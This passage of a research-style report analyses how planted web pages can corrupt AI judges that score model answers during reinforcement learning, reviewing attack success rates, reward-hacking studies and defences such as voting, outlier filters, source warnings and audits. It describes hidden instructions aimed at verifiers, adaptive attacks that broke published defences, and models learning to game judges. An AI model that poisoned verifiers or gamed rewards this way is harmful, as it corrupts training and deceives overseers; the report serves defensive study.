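The number of scorings is often public. Tong Chen and colleagues used 16 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and typically 2,000 steps, which makes 256,000 scorings. The other three values are invented for this example. Suppose 0.1% of the scorings concern the K2 recall, the verifier receives the planted article in half of those, and the article flips the label in half of the cases where the verifier receives it. The estimate is then 256,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 64 wrong labels.

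Those 64 labels are 0.025% of the run but a quarter of what the model is taught about the recall. A test of the judge's overall accuracy would miss them. Tong Chen's group stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, but a false belief about one kettle wouldn't trigger that rule either.

The estimate is an average, and the errors will probably cluster. At 32 scorings per prompt, the 256 scorings on the recall would come from eight prompts. The 64 errors could come from two prompts that were scored wrongly every time, with the other six unaffected. The formula also counts wrong labels without accounting for their effect. If an answer already scores 0 because of another error, rejecting its recall claim changes nothing. If all eight answers in a group get the same wrong score, the advantages are 0.

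The easiest mistake in estimating how often a poisoned page flips a verdict is to count retrieval twice. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports a test on a research agent called Co-STORM in which the poisoned page appeared in the search results in 60.6% of cases and its content appeared in the final report in 30.7%. The attack therefore succeeded in about 51% of the cases where the page was retrieved. The 30.7% already includes the chance of retrieval, so multiplying it by 60.6% gives 18.6%, which is far too low. Co-STORM writes reports, so these figures illustrate the calculation and don't estimate how often a judge would fail.

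How to use a paper's rates depends on where the researchers placed their pages. SearchGEO's rates apply only once a page is among the search results. ADMIT's rates already include the retriever's choice of passages, but not the chance that Google would return the page when the developer fills a cache. For a judge with a cache, ADMIT's rate should therefore be multiplied only by that chance.

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by recording what the verifier reads. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* does this for search agents by logging the exact evidence each model received. The log shows separately how many planted pages were available and how many reached the model.

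### What training with faulty rewards shows

Researchers have trained many models with faulty rewards, mostly on mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the model can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, it may stop improving or lose its ability to do the task.

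The effect of random verifier errors on learning depends on J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. When J is positive, the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At 0 it learns nothing useful, and below 0 it learns the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), for example, tests a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so J is 0.7.

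A planted page can make J negative for one topic while overall J stays close to that of an honest judge. If the article causes the judge to reject 70% of true answers about the recall and accept 50% of the denials, J for that topic is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, which is roughly plausible within a single topic but wrong for the training set as a whole.

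Some of the reassuring results about random errors probably don't apply here. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and according to Gupta and Joshi, their Qwen2.5-7B model still reached 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Each reversal affected all the answers to a question, as a planted page might. But the model could still learn the same mathematical skills from the questions with correct rewards. If most of the evidence about the K2 is wrong, correct verdicts on other subjects won't teach the model that the kettle was recalled. Even on maths, the performance of a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed.

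In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that they had deliberately given systematic errors. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the models began writing code with made-up results, and accuracy dropped to almost zero.

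The encouraging result for wrong rejections depends on the model being able to give the same answer in another form. For example, a model can drop a formatting habit and still get the sum right. But if a planted page causes the verifier to reject the recall claim, the model can avoid the penalty only by not mentioning the recall, which is what the attacker wants.

The effect of wrong acceptances depends partly on how often the model gives the rewarded answer before training, because training can only reinforce answers the model sometimes gives. A model might never say that the K2 is made of chocolate, so a page claiming this would give training nothing to reinforce. But a model whose knowledge ends before March 2026 may well say that it knows of no recall, so an attacker who wants the recall denied would be rewarding an answer the model already tends to give.

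Models can also find a judge's weaknesses without an outside attacker. Al Masoud and colleagues describe models that learned during training to write almost nothing except a stock opening phrase, because the judge accepted it. A planted page changes the evidence rather than the answer, so an ordinary false answer can earn a reward without the model discovering any trick. A filter that looks for strange answers would probably miss this kind of error.

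### No end-to-end test

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants web pages to mislead a judge and then trains a model on the judge's labels. Preprints from 2025 and 2026 cover these steps separately, though a company could have tested them together privately. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, also say that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet.

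In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues planted up to eight copies of a false claim in the collection that a search agent reads, then trained the agent with rewards based on known correct answers. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained on clean pages, switched to the false claim on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The new training reduced the rate to between 29% and 31%. This shows that a model can learn to handle planted pages better when the reward is right, but not what happens when the planted pages determine the reward.

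The missing experiment looks feasible because Tong Chen's group has released its code and data. Researchers could add a planted page to the caches of a few prompts, train one model with those caches and another with clean ones, and test both with reworded questions about the affected subject. They would need to record which chunks the verifier received and how it scored each answer, to tell a failed attack from one that never reached the verifier. Several runs with different random seeds would help, since the effect on a single subject could be small.

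## Defences and how well they hold

A planted page influences a label only if the search returns it, the software passes its text to the verifier, and the verifier gives it weight. A developer can intervene at each of these points or check the verdict afterwards. Most published defences look for instructions in the page, and only some help against a page that contains false claims but no instructions. All of them have drawbacks, usually reduced coverage of unusual claims, extra model calls, or genuine evidence discarded by mistake.

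### Restricting the sources

The most direct defence is to let the judge search only a small part of the web. A developer can use a fixed collection of pages, as FactAlign did with its 2021 copy of Wikipedia, or restrict searches to an approved list of sites. The judge then never retrieves the attacker's new product-safety site, whether it contains instructions or false claims.

A short list of approved sites can make a judge too strict or too lenient on recent and obscure claims, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose an answer makes five true claims about the Ostrell K2, and the approved sites cover only two of them. The precision term of the VeriScore-based reward, F/(T + 1), gives the answer 2/6, or 0.33, instead of the 5/6, or 0.83, it would get with full coverage. Over many prompts, the model would learn to leave out true facts that few sites report. The contradiction rule gives the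 same answer a score of 1, but it also gives 1 to an answer with five invented claims on matters that no approved site mentions.

An approved list also needs upkeep, since listed domains can expire and other people can edit some pages on the listed sites. A trusted news site may have a comment section, for example, which the developer can exclude by listing parts of sites instead of whole domains.

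Schlichtkrull suggests searching a narrower source, a database of earlier fact-checks such as Google's FactCheck Explorer. This works well on public rumours because people often repeat misleading claims. It would rarely help a judge check a model's answer, because fact-checkers have not written about most of the claims in it.

### Removing hidden text and spotting instructions

If the judge does read the open web, the developer can load each page in a browser and keep only the text a visitor would see. This requires checking each element's colour, size and position, because a browser can draw text that nobody can see. Running a browser for every page is slower than extracting text, and the filter can also remove useful text that starts out hidden, such as a list of affected serial numbers in a collapsed panel on a recall notice.

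Stripping hidden text helps against hidden false claims as well as hidden instructions, but it has no effect on visible text.

A detector is a separate, usually small, model that reads each passage and flags suspected instructions. It needs no change to the verifier, but its false alarms remove genuine evidence. Articles about prompt injection are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, so a judge with a strict detector might have no evidence left when it checks an answer on that subject.

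The developer can also try to make the verifier itself harder to mislead. The easiest method is to mark off the retrieved text in the prompt and repeat the scoring rules after it. Training the verifier to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's prompt outranks anything in a web page, takes more work and requires access to the model's weights. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* did not test such defences because outsiders can't retrain closed commercial models. A developer who uses one of these models as the verifier can't retrain it either.

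### What happens when the attacker adapts

Developers of these defences often report that almost no attacks get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such figures mean little because the tests mostly reuse a fixed set of old attacks, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and change the attack until it worked. They did this to 12 published defences.

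Their automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the highest-scoring texts to produce better ones. In one version, a language model learns to write the texts by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model repeatedly alters the most successful texts. The group also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

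The table gives results for the ten of the 12 defences that address prompt injection. The other two are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content.

| Defence | What it does | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off part of the prompt, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% success for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
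| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

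MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and the two prompting defences as little as 1%. The definition of a successful attack differs between rows. In most rows, it means that an agent carried out an action for the attacker, but for StruQ it means that the model printed a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against comparing one defence with another.

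The Data Sentinel test is the closest to an attack on a judge. The operator asked a model to classify the sentiment of a text, but the attacker's text redefined the task, without any obvious command to disobey, as classifying the text as spam or normal. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The attack on StruQ worked mostly by imitating the operator's prompt, which an attacker could also do with a judge's published prompt.

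Someone who plants a web page would usually have a harder time than the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Those attackers had a lot of computing power and direct feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A judge's attacker rarely gets feedback from the real system, but could test and refine attacks in the same way on a private copy if the judge's model and prompt are public. People in the competition also succeeded with limited feedback. On a selected set of cases, they collectively broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%.

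Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most injected instructions found on the live web are unsophisticated, so a detector would probably catch many of the injected pages that a judge comes across by accident.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested three defences that act before the model reads anything, including rewording the query, and their small initial gains disappeared once the attacker adapted. Wang and colleagues found that filters for keywords or unnatural text did almost nothing against CREO's forged documents. Warning the agents about the attacker's current strategies helped more, but forged documents still misled or paralysed them on 60.5% to 64.9% of questions after each new warning, averaged over 15 pairings of model and test set. When the attacker then revised its strategies, the rate rose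 by 2.4 percentage points the first time and 4.7 the second.

### A reader that can only fill in a form

Another design limits what the model reading a page can pass on, since that model may obey instructions on the page. One model call, the reader, sees a single page and the claim. It fills in a few fields with fixed options, such as whether the page supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and whether the page concerns the K2 or another product. Ordinary software rejects anything outside those options and adds the site's address itself. The scorer, which can be another model call or a simple rule, sees only the completed fields.

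If the kettle-review page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to mark claims about a recall as incorrect, the reader model may obey and return "contradicts", which puts one false entry on one form. But the scorer never receives the line, so the line cannot change the scoring rules, steer later searches, break the output format for the whole answer, or affect the reading of the regulator's notice.

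The fake product-safety site gets the same entry even when the reader follows its instructions, because the reader correctly reports that the article contradicts the claim. The scorer still receives a false statement about the kettle, because the form limits what kind of text gets through but doesn't check whether the page is true. Schlichtkrull cites Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), who work on preventing prompt injection, as saying that such defences don't cover attacks that leave the flow of data unchanged.

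Under the any-contradiction rule, one false entry still reduces the reward to 0. The design also works only if the form has no free-text field, since a "brief explanation" field would let the attacker's words through again. SAGE separates reading from scoring, but its readers write summaries in ordinary prose.

The form also loses detail. A notice that covers only kettles made before a certain date would be recorded as just "supports" unless the developer had included a field for dates. The defence also requires more model calls. The verifier for the binary reward reads eight chunks in one pass, so reading them separately would turn a run of 256,000 scorings into about 2 million reader calls.

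### Judging pages separately and then voting

A judge that reads each page separately can count how many readings support each verdict. RobustRAG, the defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A few corrupted passages can then spoil only a few of the answers. Free-text answers are hard to combine because the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Everest" and "Sagarmatha", but a judge with a fixed set of verdicts avoids this problem.

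Suppose a search for the K2 recall returns ten pages. Four report the recall, five are shop pages that don't mention it, and one is the planted article. A judge that reads each page separately gives four verdicts of "supported", five of "not enough evidence" and one of "contradicted". If it ignores the "not enough evidence" verdicts and goes with the majority of the rest, it accepts the claim by four to one. Under the any-contradiction rule, the planted article alone would make it reject the claim.

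The margin determines how many pages the attacker needs. If planted pages replace only shop pages, the attacker needs five to outvote the four genuine reports. If they each displace a genuine report from the top ten, three are enough, because one report remains against three denials.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also uses the search ranking. Its system answers the question from each page separately and drops pages that don't address it. A small model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. In a final call, a model reads the selected pages together. In the kettle example, the system would keep the four reports and discard the planted article.

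Shen and colleagues tested this with ten retrieved pages, one of which contained an injected instruction. The table shows the percentage of answers to RealtimeQA, a set of open-domain questions, that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Model | Method | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All pages in one prompt | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keyword version | 56 | 53 | 55 |
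| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | All pages in one prompt | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG, keyword version | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

Both defences held up well against one malicious page, and ReliabilityRAG lost little or no performance when there was no attack. Both were tested on systems that answer questions, not on AI judges. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages that contain false statements instead of instructions. Neither attack was revised to defeat the defence, and Nasr and colleagues criticise tests of this kind.

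ReliabilityRAG's mathematical guarantee is narrower than the table might suggest. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages, or two out of ten, and that the contradiction model rarely errs. With eight genuine pages and a typical value for the theorem's free constant (0.4), the model must wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine pages no more than 5% of the time, and miss one between a genuine and a planted page no more than about 17% of the time. The contradiction model used in the paper was 70.2% accurate on a test of deliberately hard examples, so a careful attacker might push its errors past those limits. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees protection only for a sufficiently large number of pages and gives no probability for ten.

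For larger searches, the system draws 20 random pairs of pages from the top 50, strongly favouring high ranks. Under the published settings, the first page has about a 10% chance of being picked in each of the 40 draws, while the fiftieth has about 0.06%. Much of the protection against a low-ranked page therefore comes from rarely reading it. On RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed at 72% when the planted page ranked fiftieth but fell to 54% when it ranked first. A judge that keeps only three snippets doesn't get this protection, because it has no low-ranked pages to skip.

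Voting also assumes that the pages are independent. An attacker with five sites gets five votes, because search results don't show that one person owns them. In ADMIT's tests, where half of the ten passages were planted, voting page by page made the attack more successful. Voting can also fail without an attacker, since ten newspapers that copied one mistaken press release would outvote a correct notice. Counting independent origins would be better than counting pages, but it requires tracing those origins, which Haochen Zhao and colleagues trained their reward model to do.

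Even without an attacker, most pages can be wrong about a new event. On the day of the recall, the regulator's notice might be the only page to report it, while several older reviews call the kettle safe. A judge that followed the majority would then reject the true claim.

Reading pages separately also takes more model calls. With ten pages, ReliabilityRAG needs ten answers, up to 45 comparisons by the small model, and a final answer, while an ordinary judge makes one call. Separate reading also makes it harder to check a claim that depends on combining two pages.

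### Filters that look for the odd passage out

Some filters compare the passages before the verifier reads them and remove those that don't fit. They take less computation than voting because they need only some word counts and the numerical representations the retriever has already computed. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested two existing filters and one of their own, GLAD.

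TrustRAG divides the passages into two clusters and removes the smaller one. RAGDefender combines word-based clustering with a search for isolated passages. GLAD retrieves 20 passages and gives each a suspicion score with two parts. One part comes from the passage's average similarity to the others:

coh(e_i) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ cos(v_i, v_j), summed over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the numerical representation of passage e_i, cos measures how similar two representations are, and k is 20. Low coherence makes a passage more suspicious. The other part measures how much the passage's vocabulary differs from that of the largest group of passages. GLAD gives the two parts equal weight and keeps the ten least suspicious passages.

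A language model created the attack by writing five false sentences for each claim in the training data, 58,385 sentences in total. These made up 3.1% of the evidence collection for RAWFC, a fact-checking dataset with three possible labels, and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW, which has six. The verifier was DeBERTa, a small classifier that the researchers trained on the retrieved evidence. The table shows its F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrong ones, averaged over five runs.

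| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.137 | 0.239 |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination halved the score, and GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, the loss was about as large as the variation between runs, so the differences between filters mean little. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, and RAGDefender removed 27% to 38%. But GLAD always discards 10 of 20 passages, and discarding 10 at random would remove half of the planted ones on average.

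The most important limit for judges is that Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the verifier's training evidence and tested the verifier on clean evidence. Their results therefore measure how badly false evidence damages a verifier during training and how much of that damage a filter can prevent, but not what happens when a trained verifier retrieves a planted page while checking an answer. The results matter most to developers who train their own verifiers on web evidence, because such a verifier could misjudge even honest pages.

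The attacker also knew nothing about the filters, and Qazi and colleagues say the most pressing next step is to test them against an attacker who does. Such an attacker could borrow vocabulary from genuine pages, as ADMIT's attacker could. Like voting, filters of this type treat the majority as genuine, so if most of the passages come from the attacker or are out of date, the filter will treat the regulator's notice as the outlier.

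When the evidence contained no attack, GLAD changed the F1 score by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs.

### Fact-checks and source warnings

Counting pages cannot settle a dispute when the minority is right, so a judge also needs information about the sources. Schlichtkrull tested how much such information would help 19 models. Each model played a research assistant that had found a document while working on a task and had to decide whether to pass the information on to the user. All 60 documents were attacks, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios, and Schlichtkrull edited them. In the finance example he prints, the document advertises an investment service with steady monthly returns and contains no instructions to the model.

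Each case was run with no protection, with a fact-check refuting the document, with a warning about its source, and with both the fact-check and the warning. The vulnerability rate is the percentage of documents that the model passed along.

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini (high) | 85.0% | 58.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
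| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

The source warning helped almost every model more than the fact-check did. Larger models weren't consistently better, and in the Llama and Claude families the smallest model tested was the least vulnerable. Fake charities were the hardest case, since 18 of the 19 models passed along all ten.

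However, Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings himself for each document, knowing that it was false. The experiment therefore shows that models use a correct warning when they get one, but it doesn't measure how often a judge could obtain one. He reports that the best automated fact-checkers correctly verify 60% to 65% of real-world claims. If a system produced a useful fact-check for 60% of the documents and nothing for the others, GPT-4.1's rate would be about 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 90% = 63%, well above the 45% in the table.

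The experiment also included no honest documents, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, though it would be useless as a judge. A mistaken warning could lead a judge to dismiss the regulator's notice.

Telling the model to be sceptical takes far fewer resources. Schlichtkrull repeated the test on Grok 3 with xAI's published instructions, which include advice not to trust sources blindly. Without any fact-check or warning, the model's vulnerability rate was 65.0% with these instructions, compared with 91.7% under a generic prompt. When he removed the lines about distrusting sources, the rate rose only to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the prompt.

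Source warnings are more practical for a judge than fact-checks, because a note on who runs a site can be used for every claim whose search leads there, not just one. The judge needs the site's address to use the note. A new domain would have no note at first, so the developer would have to decide whether to treat a missing note as suspicious. Doing so would catch the week-old safety site, but also many honest small sites.

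### Checks after the verdict

Some planted pages will get through, so a developer also needs a way to find the verdicts those pages changed. This requires logging the exact text the verifier received, along with its address and when it was retrieved. Storing the log costs little, particularly when many rollouts share one cache.

The system can use the log to rescore an answer with each source removed in turn. The verdict depends on a page if removing that page changes it. In the ten-page kettle example, a judge using the any-contradiction rule would score the answer 0 with all ten pages and 1 without the planted article, so the system would flag that article for review. The system should remove whole pages rather than chunks, because one article can supply several of the chunks that the verifier reads.

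This requires one extra verifier call per page. A developer training with groups of eight rollouts could avoid most of these calls by skipping groups in which all eight scores agree, since equal scores give no training signal. This shortcut doesn't work if the labels are used as preference pairs or evaluation results.

A system that tests its verdict by removing one page at a time can miss two planted pages that tell the same story, because the verdict stays the same when either one is removed. To catch them, the system would have to remove related pages together, such as those that share an owner or much of their wording. It would miss related pages that it failed to recognise, so the developer would still need a way to tell which sources are independent.

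Flagging verdicts that depend on a single page would give reviewers many false alarms, because legitimate verdicts often depend on one page too, especially for recent or obscure claims. Grouping the flagged verdicts by page makes the work manageable. Suppose 2% of 256,000 scorings, or 5,120 verdicts, each depend on a single page. If each page affected 32 verdicts, reviewers would have 160 pages to examine, which would take about 27 hours at ten minutes each. The 2% and the 32 are invented, and live search would spread the verdicts over more pages. While a page awaits review, the developer can leave the whole group of rollouts out of training, since giving only the doubtful answers a 0 would teach the model to avoid them.

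Liu and colleagues designed another check specifically for AI judges. It scores an answer against the correct reference answer and then again against a deliberately false one, such as "Penguin". An honest correct answer passes only the first time, so an answer that passes both times is probably manipulating the judge. In their tests, the attacker submitted a reworded copy of the question as the answer. In ordinary scoring, o1 accepted 99.8% of these attacks. With the check added, it classified 99.1% of all answers correctly. The check barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy stayed at about 40%.

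They tested manipulated answers but no retrieved pages. A developer could adapt the idea by asking the verifier about a claim and then about its opposite. If a hidden instruction made the verifier return "contradicted" for anything about the recall, it would reject both statements, which can't both be false. The fake safety site would pass this check, because a verifier that relied on the article would consistently reject the recall and accept its denial.
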